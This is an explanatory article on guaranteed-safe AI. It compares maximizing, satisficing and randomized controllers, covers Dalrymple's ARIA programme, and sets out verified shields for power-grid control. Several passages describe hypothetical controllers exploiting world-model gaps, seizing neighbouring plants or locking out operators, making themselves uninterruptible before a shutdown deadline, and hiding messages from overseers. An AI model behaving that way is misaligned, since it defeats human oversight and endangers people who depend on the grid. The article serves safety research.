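# Satisficing and randomized controllers in guaranteed-safe AI

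## Verified controllers and the choice between maximizing and doing enough

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers deploy an AI system only when it comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They object that existing practice relies on testing, because a test that finds no problem is weak evidence that none exists. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Regulators expect stronger evidence of safety for aircraft and nuclear plants, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for at least the same standard for AI systems that could do comparable damage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its research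 directions. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is building tools for it, currently mainly for cybersecurity.

The guarantee concerns safety. It doesn't specify how hard a system should push for performance once it is safe enough, so it doesn't determine which of many safe systems should run. We could run the one that performs best, or any that performs well enough, perhaps chosen at random.

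### The three components on a power grid

Dispatch means deciding, from minute to minute, how much power each plant and battery should deliver so that supply matches demand. Human operators cautiously keep backup plants running at part load in case something fails. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing. An AI controller that predicted weather and demand better could save some of that money, but a bad one could cause a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which killed at least eight people. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which worked on using machine learning to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, grid operators don't adopt such controllers because the controllers lack safety guarantees.

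A controller, or policy, is the rule or program that turns observations into actions. Here, it turns meter readings and forecasts into orders to power plants. Guaranteed-safe AI pairs it with three other components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. For the grid, it contains equations for power flow through the lines, generator response, demand and weather. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody can assign it a well-founded probability. An attack on a particular substation is an example, whereas tomorrow's wind involves ordinary (Bayesian) uncertainty, which meteorologists can express as a probability. Using a set avoids committing to one probability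 for the attack, but the verifier then has to check every distribution in the set. A set of distributions that is closed and convex is called a credal set.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires a world model to cover every future effect that bears on the safety specification, and to err on the pessimistic side where feasible. This is hard even for a power grid, where the physics is well understood. *Power System CBFs* (2026), a paper about control barrier functions (certificates that a system will stay inside a safe region), finds that in earlier work, some researchers learn their certificates from data, which introduces approximation errors. Others derive them for simplified models that leave out the algebraic power-flow constraints. Reachability analysis, which encloses every trajectory a system could follow, can verify a 30-bus test network without simplifying the model, but a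 national grid is much larger.

The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple offers two examples for the grid: voltage must never fall below a certain level, and the system must always hold a certain number of minutes of backup power. A specification can also be probabilistic. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes an upper bound on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, unlike the open-ended reward that AI developers usually train a system to increase. They explain in a footnote that this is "to relieve optimisation pressure". Once the voltage stays within its limits with the required probability, the controller gains nothing by making it safer still. The framework therefore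 already defines what is enough for safety. Whether it should do the same for performance is a separate question, since the cost of running a grid can nearly always come down a little further.

The *verifier* takes a controller and a world model and proves, or bounds, how far the controller meets the specification. In Dalrymple's workflow for the grid, an AI system produces the controller and a mathematical argument for its safety, and a separate proof-checker examines that argument before anyone switches the controller on. This division matters because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people who trust the checker don't need to understand how the controller works inside.

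Checking can also continue during operation. A *shield* is a verified filter that blocks or replaces a controller's unsafe actions. *Runtime assurance* means monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a trusted backup controller when the main controller can no longer be shown to be safe. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, describes cyber-physical applications of this kind, in which the certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

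### What the guarantee amounts to

The word "guarantee" covers claims of different strengths. A formal proof shows that the controller never breaks the specification in any situation the world model allows. A sound probability bound is weaker. It shows that the probability of a violation is at most some number, which may well be an overestimate but can't be an underestimate. The nuclear industry uses such figures, and Dalrymple cites a common requirement that the chance of dangerous failure be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. An asymptotic estimate is weaker still. It converges on the right answer with more computing time, but when the computation stops, there may be no known bound on the remaining error.

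Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 6 offers only asymptotic convergence. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the space of possibilities the check has covered after a finite time, level 9 gives a sound bound (a formal proof is the special case where the bound is zero), and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, though their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits asymptotic guarantees. If a regulator sets the limit at one in 10,000, a sound bound excludes every controller that exceeds the limit in the model, whereas an unfinished estimate may let some through.

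All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. The *soundness* that matters to people on the grid is that whatever the verifier accepts is safe once deployed. This also requires the model to be right about everything that bears on safety.

### Two design problems

Suppose that many controllers pass. For a controller π, let J(π) be its performance according to the world model, and let v(π) be its violation probability, which is the model's probability that π breaks the specification over a stated period. If the model is a set of distributions, v(π) is the highest value across the set. Let p be the highest violation probability that society will accept, and let b be the performance bar, the level of task success at which a controller counts as good enough. Designers can then choose between two problems.

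| | Maximize within the safety limit | Do enough within the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find the π with the highest J(π) among those with v(π) ≤ p | Find any π with v(π) ≤ p and J(π) ≥ b |
| What people must decide beforehand | p | p and b |
| Solution | One controller, or a few that tie | A set of controllers, possibly empty |

Engineers call the condition v(π) ≤ p a chance constraint. It is the same in both columns, and so is the verifier.

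Grid engineers normally write dispatch in the first form, with hard limits in place of a probability. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) minimizes the total cost of generation, a quadratic function of each generator's output. The constraints require supply to equal demand plus losses, and they keep generators, lines, voltages and rates of change within their limits. Adding a budget gives the second form. Suppose today's operators run the system for £1 million a day, the bar is £950,000, and the cheapest safe schedule in the model costs £880,000. The £880,000 schedule solves the first problem, while any safe schedule costing £950,000 or less solves the second.

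The result therefore depends on the bar, which somebody has to choose. At £880,000, the second problem becomes the same as the first. At £1 million, a controller that merely repeats what the operators already do will pass. At £850,000, no controller passes, so the designers must choose a less demanding bar or accept more risk.

### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

A *maximizer* is a controller that designers choose because no available alternative scores higher on the objective. Under a safety constraint, only controllers that pass the verifier are available.

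A *satisficer* is a controller that designers accept because it meets a set threshold, with no further reward for exceeding it. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces it to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an option ought to be, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. Aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

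Simon proposed satisficing because he thought that people and firms could not carry out the calculations that maximizing demands. A manager could instead find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and he held that "Neither approach, in general, dominates the other". In his example of a factory smoothing its production, assuming quadratic costs makes the best rule easy to compute, but that rule is optimal only under the assumption and at most satisfactory in the real factory. Dispatch with quadratic generation costs has the same structure, so in Simon's terms an engineer who maximizes inside a grid model is already satisficing with respect to the real grid. AI safety researchers have borrowed his word for a different worry. They expect computers to find the optimum easily, and they fear that it may be dangerous.

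A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions human operators tend to take. It ranks those actions by expected score and samples at random from the best fraction q of them, so with q at 0.1 it draws from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the design while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, including a bound on expected cost that depends on q and on how costly the base distribution is. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but the resemblance is looser than that suggests. Simon's decision maker compares each option with an aspiration level, which may shift with experience, and doesn't need to randomize. A quantilizer does randomize, and it sets no level that an option must reach, so it will draw from the top tenth of a batch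 even if the whole batch is poor.

Many controllers may pass the bar, but a program has to return one in particular, so whether to randomize is a separate decision from where to set the bar. The program could return the first passing controller it finds, as Simon's decision maker would. It could also draw one at random, either with equal probability for each or with probabilities taken from a base distribution. Returning the highest scorer would also satisfy the second design problem, but it would give the same answer as the first. A team that trains a controller as hard as it can and then confirms that it clears the bar therefore meets the formal definition of satisficing while in practice maximizing. Taking the first controller found can also favor maximizing, because a search that climbs towards high scores tends to reach the bar by the same route that leads to the maximum.

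### Ten plans out of ten thousand

In a hypothetical power grid, the world model covers fuel costs, line limits and voltages. Its one gap is that it treats an ageing transformer as new, so it omits the gradual damage that heavy loading does to the insulation. The designers search through dispatch plans for the coming week, each of which is a very simple controller, and 10,000 of them pass the verifier. For simplicity, we assume that all 10,000 also reach the performance bar.

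In 9,990 of these plans, the transformer carries a load it can withstand. In the other ten, it carries so much that the insulation fails and a district loses power. Those ten plans score best because they send cheap wind power through the transformer, while the others pay for a gas plant on the far side of it, and the model leaves out the cost of a ruined transformer. Because of this omission, the verifier also misses the damage. The proofs are still correct, since each of the 10,000 plans is safe in the world that the model describes.

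Choosing the plan with the highest score yields one of the ten.

The example assumes that the gap and the high scores go together, and only evidence can show how often real gaps behave that way. If some do, the verifier cannot settle whether designers should also keep a verified controller from maximizing, with a satisficing threshold or a random draw, or whether proper verification would make that restraint redundant.

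Researchers have three broad answers:

- Let the optimizer pursue performance freely and put a verified shield between it and the world, the arrangement that *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) both apply to electricity.
- Bound the optimization itself, whether by a bar, by a random draw or, as *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* urges, by building agents that have no objective function to maximize.
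- Require the guarantee to hold in the worst case over many world models, so that a plan which exploits a gap in one of them fails in another.

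## What the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI documents ask of a controller

The people who proposed guaranteed-safe AI have partly answered the question of restraint in their own designs. They limit the safety specification, the time for which a controller runs and, in one document, the score that it pursues. Readers easily mistake one of these limits for another, because each defines some kind of "enough". Three ideas in particular need separating:

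- A *saturable safety specification* is one that a controller can satisfy completely, after which extra safety earns it nothing. "Voltage never falls below the limit" is saturable, and it leaves the cost of running the grid entirely open.
- A *capped performance objective* stops rewarding success at the task above some level. If the cap on savings is £50,000 a day, a schedule that saves £120,000 scores no better than one that saves £50,000.
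- A *randomized choice* picks by lot among controllers that are all acceptable.

A design can have any of these without the others. Ordinary dispatch software, for example, has saturable limits on voltage and line loading but also minimizes cost.

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, published an early draft of the plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) sketches how the plan would handle each of thirteen problems. In 2024 he reworked the plan into the first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and he and colleagues described the wider family of guaranteed-safe approaches. Ammann rewrote the thesis in May 2026, after ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed methods for training controllers.

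| Document | Saturable safety specification | Capped performance objective | Randomized choice of controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad (2022) | Yes | No | Only to settle a bargain between stakeholders |
| *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) | Yes | Yes, at a success probability of, say, 98% | No |
| First ARIA thesis (2024) | Yes | No | No |
| Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) | Yes | No | No |
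| Ammann (2026) | Yes | No | No |

None of the five documents calls for drawing a controller at random from those that pass the verifier, and only the 2023 list caps performance. Designers could usually add a cap or a random draw, since the texts mostly omit these features without ruling them out.

### Safety features that reach zero

The 2022 draft describes an AI system that would bring humanity through the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI, without adding worse risks of its own. Dalrymple intended the system to be temporary. He called it a compromise forced by short timelines and slow progress on the theory of human values, and he expected something more ambitious to follow. He could therefore settle for a specification that covers only part of what people care about.

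That specification rests on Dalrymple's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which concerns features of a trajectory, the whole course of events over a finite period. It holds that there is a set of such features that people can understand, each taking a value in (−∞, 0], and that humanity very probably survives if all of them are near 0. It also holds that technology within reach of known science can, with high probability, bring all the features to 0, which Dalrymple calls saturating them.

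On the grid, suppose that the lowest permitted voltage on a line is 380 kilovolts, and let V be the lowest voltage that the line reaches during the week. The feature could then be

φ = min(0, V − 380).

A week in which the voltage dips to 375 scores −5. A week scores 0 whether its lowest voltage is 381 or 400. Because 0 is the highest possible score, a controller can't make up for a shortage of backup power by holding the voltage unusually high.

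Such features are easy to find for a power line but not for the survival of humanity. Dalrymple was hopeful because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalizing the boundaries between agents and their surroundings. He was looking for a property, which he called Q, somewhere in the wide range between not killing everyone and achieving everything humans would endorse on ideal reflection.

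In a reply below the draft, davidad adds that Q should also guarantee "some baseline minimum of good things", such as everyone having resources for at least their previous standard of living. Every candidate policy has to meet this floor, which looks like a performance bar because it requires benefits as well as the absence of harm. The draft then looks for the best candidate. Reinforcement learning searches for policies that "perform well" on the stakeholders' preferences, and a bargaining step selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another, which a satisficer would have no reason to require.

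Dalrymple and colleagues turned the idea into a general rule that a safety specification may include a bounded reward function but not an unbounded evaluation of the state of the world. In a footnote about relieving optimization pressure, they explain that a controller can completely satisfy a specification only if the degree of satisfaction has a maximum, at least in theory.

The pressure to keep optimizing stops only if the reward has a maximum and the controller can reach it. The 2022 draft includes reachability in its hypothesis. For example, a reward equal to minus the daily fuel bill has an upper bound of zero, because the bill can't be negative. But no real schedule brings the bill to zero, so a controller with this reward would have a reason to keep looking for savings until it found the cheapest feasible schedule.

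The footnote applies only to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers produce the AI system that the verifier examines, and one of their examples is a maximizer. For a data centre with security requirements and legal limits on computing power, they propose a model trained for "optimal allocation within economic, legal, and security constraints". In their specification for the same data centre, they also mention efficient allocation according to business agreements. So the rule about boundedness covers performance if developers put it in the specification, but otherwise nothing in the framework limits it.

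### Why a yes-or-no goal still needs a cap

Suppose the grid controller's only goal is to get through the winter without a blackout. This goal is binary, so success leaves nothing more to achieve, but until the winter ends the controller can nearly always make success a little more likely. It could stockpile fuel, take over a neighbouring region's power plants, or lock out human operators who might make a mistake. AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the fact that very different goals all make power useful.

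Dalrymple addresses the problem directly in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He wants a task that is bounded in the sense that a search can feasibly find a plan which really does maximize the score, and he sets these conditions on the score and the model behind it:

1. The measure of performance has a lower and an upper bound, or is simply binary.
2. It judges whole trajectories, including the AI's actions, because a measure that looked only at states of the world could let the end justify any means.
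3. The score stops rising once the probability of success reaches a reasonable level, for which he suggests 98%.
4. The score falls as the world diverges from the course it would have taken with no powerful AI acting.
5. The model leaves human behaviour largely open, as Knightian uncertainty.

The condition on human behaviour fixes a flaw in the penalty for divergence. If the model predicted exactly what people would do without AI, a controller could keep divergence low by making sure they did it. Dalrymple argues that when the model makes no such prediction, the most effective way to limit divergence is to leave people alone.

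In symbols that are not Dalrymple's, let P(π) be the probability that plan π succeeds, D(π) its divergence from the status quo, and λ the weight on divergence. The score is then roughly

S(π) = min(P(π), 0.98) − λD(π).

A controller might have to choose between two plans for the winter. The modest plan adjusts the region's own plants and succeeds with probability 98.5%. The aggressive plan also takes control of the neighbouring region and succeeds with probability 99.9%. A controller that maximized P would choose the aggressive plan. Under the cap, both plans score 0.98, so the controller chooses the modest one because its penalty for divergence is smaller.

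A satisficer with a threshold of 98% would accept either plan, so it might well return the aggressive one. Here a maximizer of a well-built score is more restrained than the satisficer. Dalrymple tries to write a score that is safe to maximize, and doesn't object to maximizing as such.

The choice of plan then depends heavily on D, but the list doesn't define divergence. The search gains nothing by raising the probability of success above 98%, but it does gain by lowering measured divergence, so it will favour any plan whose side effects D fails to register. One commenter raised what seems a fair question: how could a system keep divergence low and still achieve anything, when every useful action has knock-on effects on the future?

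The cap applies to the plan, not to the AI system that searches for it. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple says he wants to contain the power of the underlying systems and limit its use, and that this doesn't require building systems that can only do bounded tasks. A superintelligent system would work inside a sealed computing environment, and only plans for bounded tasks over finite periods would leave it. He would also penalize complicated plans, so that the system has too little room to hide messages in them.

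The later documents keep something like the 98% cap, but only for safety. A controller that meets the upper bound on harm in the first ARIA thesis has no reason to acquire more power for the sake of safety. The thesis sets no similar limit on how reliably or how well the controller does its job.

### Deadlines

Dalrymple also wanted to limit how long a controller keeps trying, so he devised what he calls a shutdown timer. Researchers had struggled to design agents with a shutdown button, because an agent tends to have a reason either to stop people pressing the button or to get them to press it. A timer gives the agent nothing to manipulate, since the deadline arrives whatever the agent does.

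The timer works through the reward, which turns sharply negative after the deadline. Suppose a task lasts T steps and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the agent can earn at most T. If the agent is still running after the deadline, it receives a penalty of C × T, where C is greater than 1. If f is the probability that it is still running, its expected total reward is at most T − fCT. An agent that is certain to shut down in time earns at least 0, so the best policy must too. Hence T − fCT ≥ 0, which gives f ≤ 1/C. With C at 100, the best policy shuts down on time with probability at least 99%.

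This argument assumes that some policy can shut down with certainty. When a reader objected that no real machine can, Dalrymple allowed for a small chance of failure and suggested not setting C so high that it requires more reliability than the machine can achieve.

Until the deadline, the agent maximizes as before. Dalrymple gives the example of a laundry-folding agent with a ten-minute limit. It has no reason to start taking over the world if that would take a day. But if it could secure itself against interruption in two minutes, and it thought the chance of someone switching it off early was above 20%, doing so might be worthwhile.

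In the 2022 draft, the timer becomes the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, the claim that designers can set time limits under which high-performing agents avoid lock-in (arrangements that nobody can later undo). davidad is "pretty confident" of it. He suggests that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy a limit of decades and the policies it delegates tasks to very short limits. Elsewhere he has mentioned a limit of days for the top-level policy, with human operators deciding each time whether to redeploy it.

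In presenting the timer, Dalrymple warned that any combination of time and available actions sufficient to save the world would also be sufficient to take control of it. *A list of core AI safety problems* argues that the timer limits power-seeking because power has to be useful within a short period. This argument holds only for short limits, because a policy that has decades can benefit from nearly any power it acquires. If the coalition chose decades rather than days, almost all of the restraint would have to come from the verified safety features.

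Dalrymple and colleagues treat the time limit as an option. A system may run indefinitely, or it may run for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. They also have a different reason for limiting the time, which is that a shorter period makes verification easier and the guarantee more reliable. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a controller proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-hour steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99.8% over a day, 98.3% over a week, and 42% over a year.

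An expiry date of this kind is part of the surrounding infrastructure and needn't appear in the controller's reward. If the reward has no deadline, the controller might score better in the model by escaping the expiry, so the verifier would have to rule out that behaviour. Dalrymple's timer, by contrast, makes shutting down part of the controller's reward.

### Performance in the ARIA programme

The first ARIA thesis covers the controller's training under objective TA2(d), in the programme's machine-learning area. Dalrymple asks for policies with "finite-horizon safety guarantees while also achieving high performance in typical" situations, and for a backup policy that trades some performance for guarantees in a wider range of situations. He also wants AI systems to help people write quantitative specifications of both task success and safety. A specification of success could serve as a performance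 bar, but the thesis doesn't say that a controller should stop optimizing once it meets that bar.

The target for the machine-learning area as a whole sets a minimum but no maximum. In simulation, a learned controller with verified safety bounds was to perform better, and be more resilient to adverse events, than baselines without certificates. Dalrymple set this target to refute the claim that provably safe AI could never compete economically. A team with that target would want the largest possible margin over the baseline, and a cap on performance would have made its task harder.

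ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals drops the word "high" from the objective and asks for "task performance together with finite-horizon safety guarantees". The change probably doesn't reflect a lower ambition, since the call still asks for improvements in performance over baselines without certificates. It also describes rejecting any action or plan whose estimated probability of violating the specification exceeds a threshold. The call offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare full proposals, after which ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organization.

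ARIA opened applications for the larger award in June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October, but stopped the selection and never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably have chosen no team. The selection ended after ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann its director.

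The £18 million went to the programme's tooling: languages, infrastructure and interfaces for producing formal models and proofs. Ammann says the programme also changed course because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers had become less likely. It turned towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

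As a result, the programme no longer funds a dedicated team to work out how to train controllers. It expects general-purpose frontier models to supply the skill, and it builds the tools that check the results. Whoever trains a controller for a particular application now decides how hard to optimize it.

Ammann adds that when a main controller works with a monitor and a backup, the certificate must cover "safety, robustness, and performance specifications". The requirement to certify performance is new; previously, performance was something to train for and measure against a baseline.

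A certificate must certify a definite statement. The natural candidate is a threshold, such as "the daily cost stays below £950,000 with probability at least 95%". A developer who certified that and a limit on the probability of harm would have solved the second of the two design problems set out earlier, the one with a performance bar. A certificate can also compare a solution with the optimum. Branch-and-bound algorithms, which Ammann lists among the sources of certificates, prove limits on how good any solution could be, so they can show that a schedule costs at most 1% more than the cheapest possible one. The thesis doesn't choose between these forms.

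### Randomness, and what Dalrymple has said about satisficing

These documents use randomness only for other purposes. davidad would use random numbers from a publicly checkable source, such as drand, to help settle the bargain between stakeholders. In the first ARIA thesis, public random numbers help people check the verifier. Some verification methods rely on random sampling, and the checker confirms that the samples match the published numbers so that a developer can't rerun the procedure until it gives a favorable result.

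ARIA's call of April 2025 includes a phrase that points away from a random choice. It describes a highly advanced AI, kept in a secure box, that produces solutions with certificates of their "correctness and uniqueness". If many controllers meet a performance bar, none of them is the unique solution, whereas a maximization problem typically has a single answer or a few that tie. The uniqueness requirement is plausibly meant to stop the boxed AI from choosing among acceptable solutions, since it could use that freedom to favour a harmful one or to pass a message. A random draw could still meet the requirement if a public random number fixed the result, because then only one controller would be the correct outcome.

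Dalrymple has commented on satisficing at least once, when a reader suggested combining it with his shutdown-timer proposal. The reader thought an agent with a modest target might avoid turning itself into an unbounded optimizer, because such an optimizer would be harder to shut down on time. Dalrymple replied that there were probably strong synergies, and suggested that once the agent had reached its maximum expected utility, it should go on to minimize something like its energy use. This is close to his 2023 score, which ranks plans that reach the cap by how little they disturb the world. In both cases he uses the choice that a bounded goal leaves open to reduce side effects, whereas Simon's satisficer would stop at the first acceptable option.

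A commenter on the 2022 draft restated the plan as proving a theorem that a policy will, with fairly high probability under every model in a set, carry out a small, precisely defined task and have no other large-scale effect. The commenter argued that if the plan worked, there should be a toy example in which the only policies satisfying such a theorem show a new, milder kind of optimization that is "neither meliorization nor satisfaction". According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate. Neither ARIA thesis reports such a demonstration.

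## The case for an unrestricted optimizer behind a verified shield

If a verifier has shown that every action open to a controller is safe, how hard the controller optimizes does not affect safety. Its owners can let it search for the cheapest schedule with all the computing power they can afford. Settling for a performance bar would raise costs without improving safety. In the earlier dispatch example, an operator who accepted a schedule at £950,000 a day when a safe one existed at £880,000 would spend an extra £70,000 a day.

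The view also suits the way engineers now build controllers. Nobody can prove much about a large neural network directly, but the rules it must not break may be few and simple. Engineers can therefore focus the proof on a small filter, the shield, and leave the network unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The shield was meant to interfere only when safety requires it.

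### Building a shield

The construction has four steps:

1. Write an abstract model of the part of the world that matters for safety, leaving out rewards. The model must be conservative, so that anything the real system can do is also possible in the model.
2. Find the states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. Start with every state that isn't itself a failure, and delete any state where each available action might lead out of the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
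3. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose every possible outcome lies inside the set.
4. Let the learner maximize its reward using the allowed actions.

Suppose a transformer can be cool, warm, hot or failed, and that each hour the controller puts either a full or a light load on it.

| State | After an hour at full load | After an hour at light load |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | Warm | Cool |
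| Warm | Hot | Cool |
| Hot | Failed | Warm, or failed if the weather is hot |

We start with the states cool, warm and hot. From hot, even a light load might end in failure, so we delete hot. From warm, a light load leads back to cool, so we keep both. The shield therefore allows either load when the transformer is cool and only a light load when it is warm. A filter that looked only one hour ahead would allow a full load in the warm state, because hot isn't yet a failure, but the transformer might then fail under either load.

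Suppose that an hour at full load earns £10,000 and an hour at light load earns £4,000. The learner's best schedule behind the shield alternates between the two, which earns an average of £7,000 an hour. With a bar of £6,000, designers could accept a schedule that uses full load only one hour in three. That schedule earns £1,000 an hour less and is no safer in the model, since neither schedule can ever lead to failure.

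Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in position for three seconds after each change. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94, three seconds at the full rate could fill the tank. The learner must save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that the learner isn't told and the shield's model omits.

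They prove that such shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that no learner can violate the specification if the environment behaves as the model allows. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking it might lead to a violation whatever the learner does afterwards. So, given the model, the shield doesn't stop the optimizer from achieving anything it could have achieved safely.

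In their experiments, the shield didn't reduce performance either. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. On the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield left the score unchanged and prevented every violation of two rules about when the submarine may surface. These are small simulations, and in the grid worlds the team also tested, the shield had an exact model of its environment.

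### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could eventually lead to failure, however small the probability. On a road with other drivers, that might mean never moving. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a limit on relative risk instead. For each action a, their method computes r(a), the lowest probability of a violation that is still achievable after taking a. If r* is the lowest such value among the available actions, the shield allows a when

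δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

With δ at 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ at 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ at 0 it blocks nothing. This relative limit always leaves at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit might leave none in a dangerous state. But the permitted risk grows with the risk of the safest action. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to a 2% risk when the safest carries 1%, and up to 40% when the safest carries 20%.

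Jansen and colleagues also describe iterative weakening. If the learner stops making progress, the shield lowers δ until progress resumes, then restores it. This is a sensible way to get a warehouse robot out of a corner, but performance then partly determines the safety limit. That is hard to reconcile with the case for an unrestricted optimizer, which depends on keeping the two separate.

They tested the shield, with weakening, on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They first learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² for a typical maze, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. The results cover 300 training games for each maze:

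| Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

Shielding raised the score in every maze. But against three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

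Logic shields take a softer approach. In Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, the shield doesn't divide actions into allowed and forbidden. It makes each action more or less likely according to how safe it probably is:

new probability of a = old probability of a × P(safe if a) / P(safe overall).

In their driving example, sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To simplify, suppose that without the shield the car would accelerate half the time and brake half the time, and that braking is always safe. Overall safety is then 0.64, and the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 22%. This lowers the chance of a crash from 36% to about 16%, which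 is a real improvement but not a guarantee of safety.

The advantage is that a learner can train through such a shield, because small changes in the policy produce small changes in the shield's output. Yang and colleagues combined the shield with a penalty for unsafe policies and tested it on three games, using sensors that were more than 99% accurate. Their learner committed 51.3% fewer violations than one without a shield and 24.5% fewer than one with an ordinary yes-or-no shield, and it earned slightly more reward than either.

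Neither kind of soft shield limits the total risk over a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a system that has an unavoidable 10% risk at the end and two optional gambles before it, each with another 10% risk. A relative shield with δ at 0.5 allows the first gamble because it raises the risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. It allows the second for the same reason. A controller that takes both gambles fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which would exceed an overall limit of 20%.

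Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep total risk within the limit and also never interfere with a controller that is already safe. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the controller into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a profitable exit that leads to disaster, and the limit on disaster is 50%. A controller that takes the profitable exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that takes it in both is certain to fail. When a controller in the left room heads for the profitable exit, the shield has no record of what it would have done in the right room. Blocking it might interfere with a safe controller, but a shield that allows the profitable exit in both rooms permits an unsafe one.

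So a shield is guaranteed to leave the optimizer every safe controller only when the permitted risk is zero. When the permitted risk is above zero, designers have to decide which safe controllers to reject. A verifier that examines a complete controller before deployment avoids this problem because it can check the controller's behavior in both rooms.

Heck and colleagues then build shields that do keep the total risk within the limit. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add an agent's recorded choices one at a time, keeping each addition only if the riskiest controller the shield permits would still meet the limit. In one test, an agent managing a device's battery power had a 47.9% risk of failure against a limit of 1%. A version of Jansen's shield that limits added risk rather than relative risk blocked nothing. The classical shield reduced the risk to zero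 and allowed 77.1% of the agent's choices, while the new shield allowed 79.2% with a risk of 1.0%. The difference was much larger for a delivery drone with a 20% limit, where the classical shield allowed 20.7% of choices and the new one allowed 65.6%.

### Runtime assurance with a backup controller

Engineers who control physical machines often use a form of runtime assurance called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a main controller, which may be an unverified neural network, with a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe. A monitor switches control to the backup, and it must do so early enough for the backup to recover, since aircraft and cars can't stop instantly.

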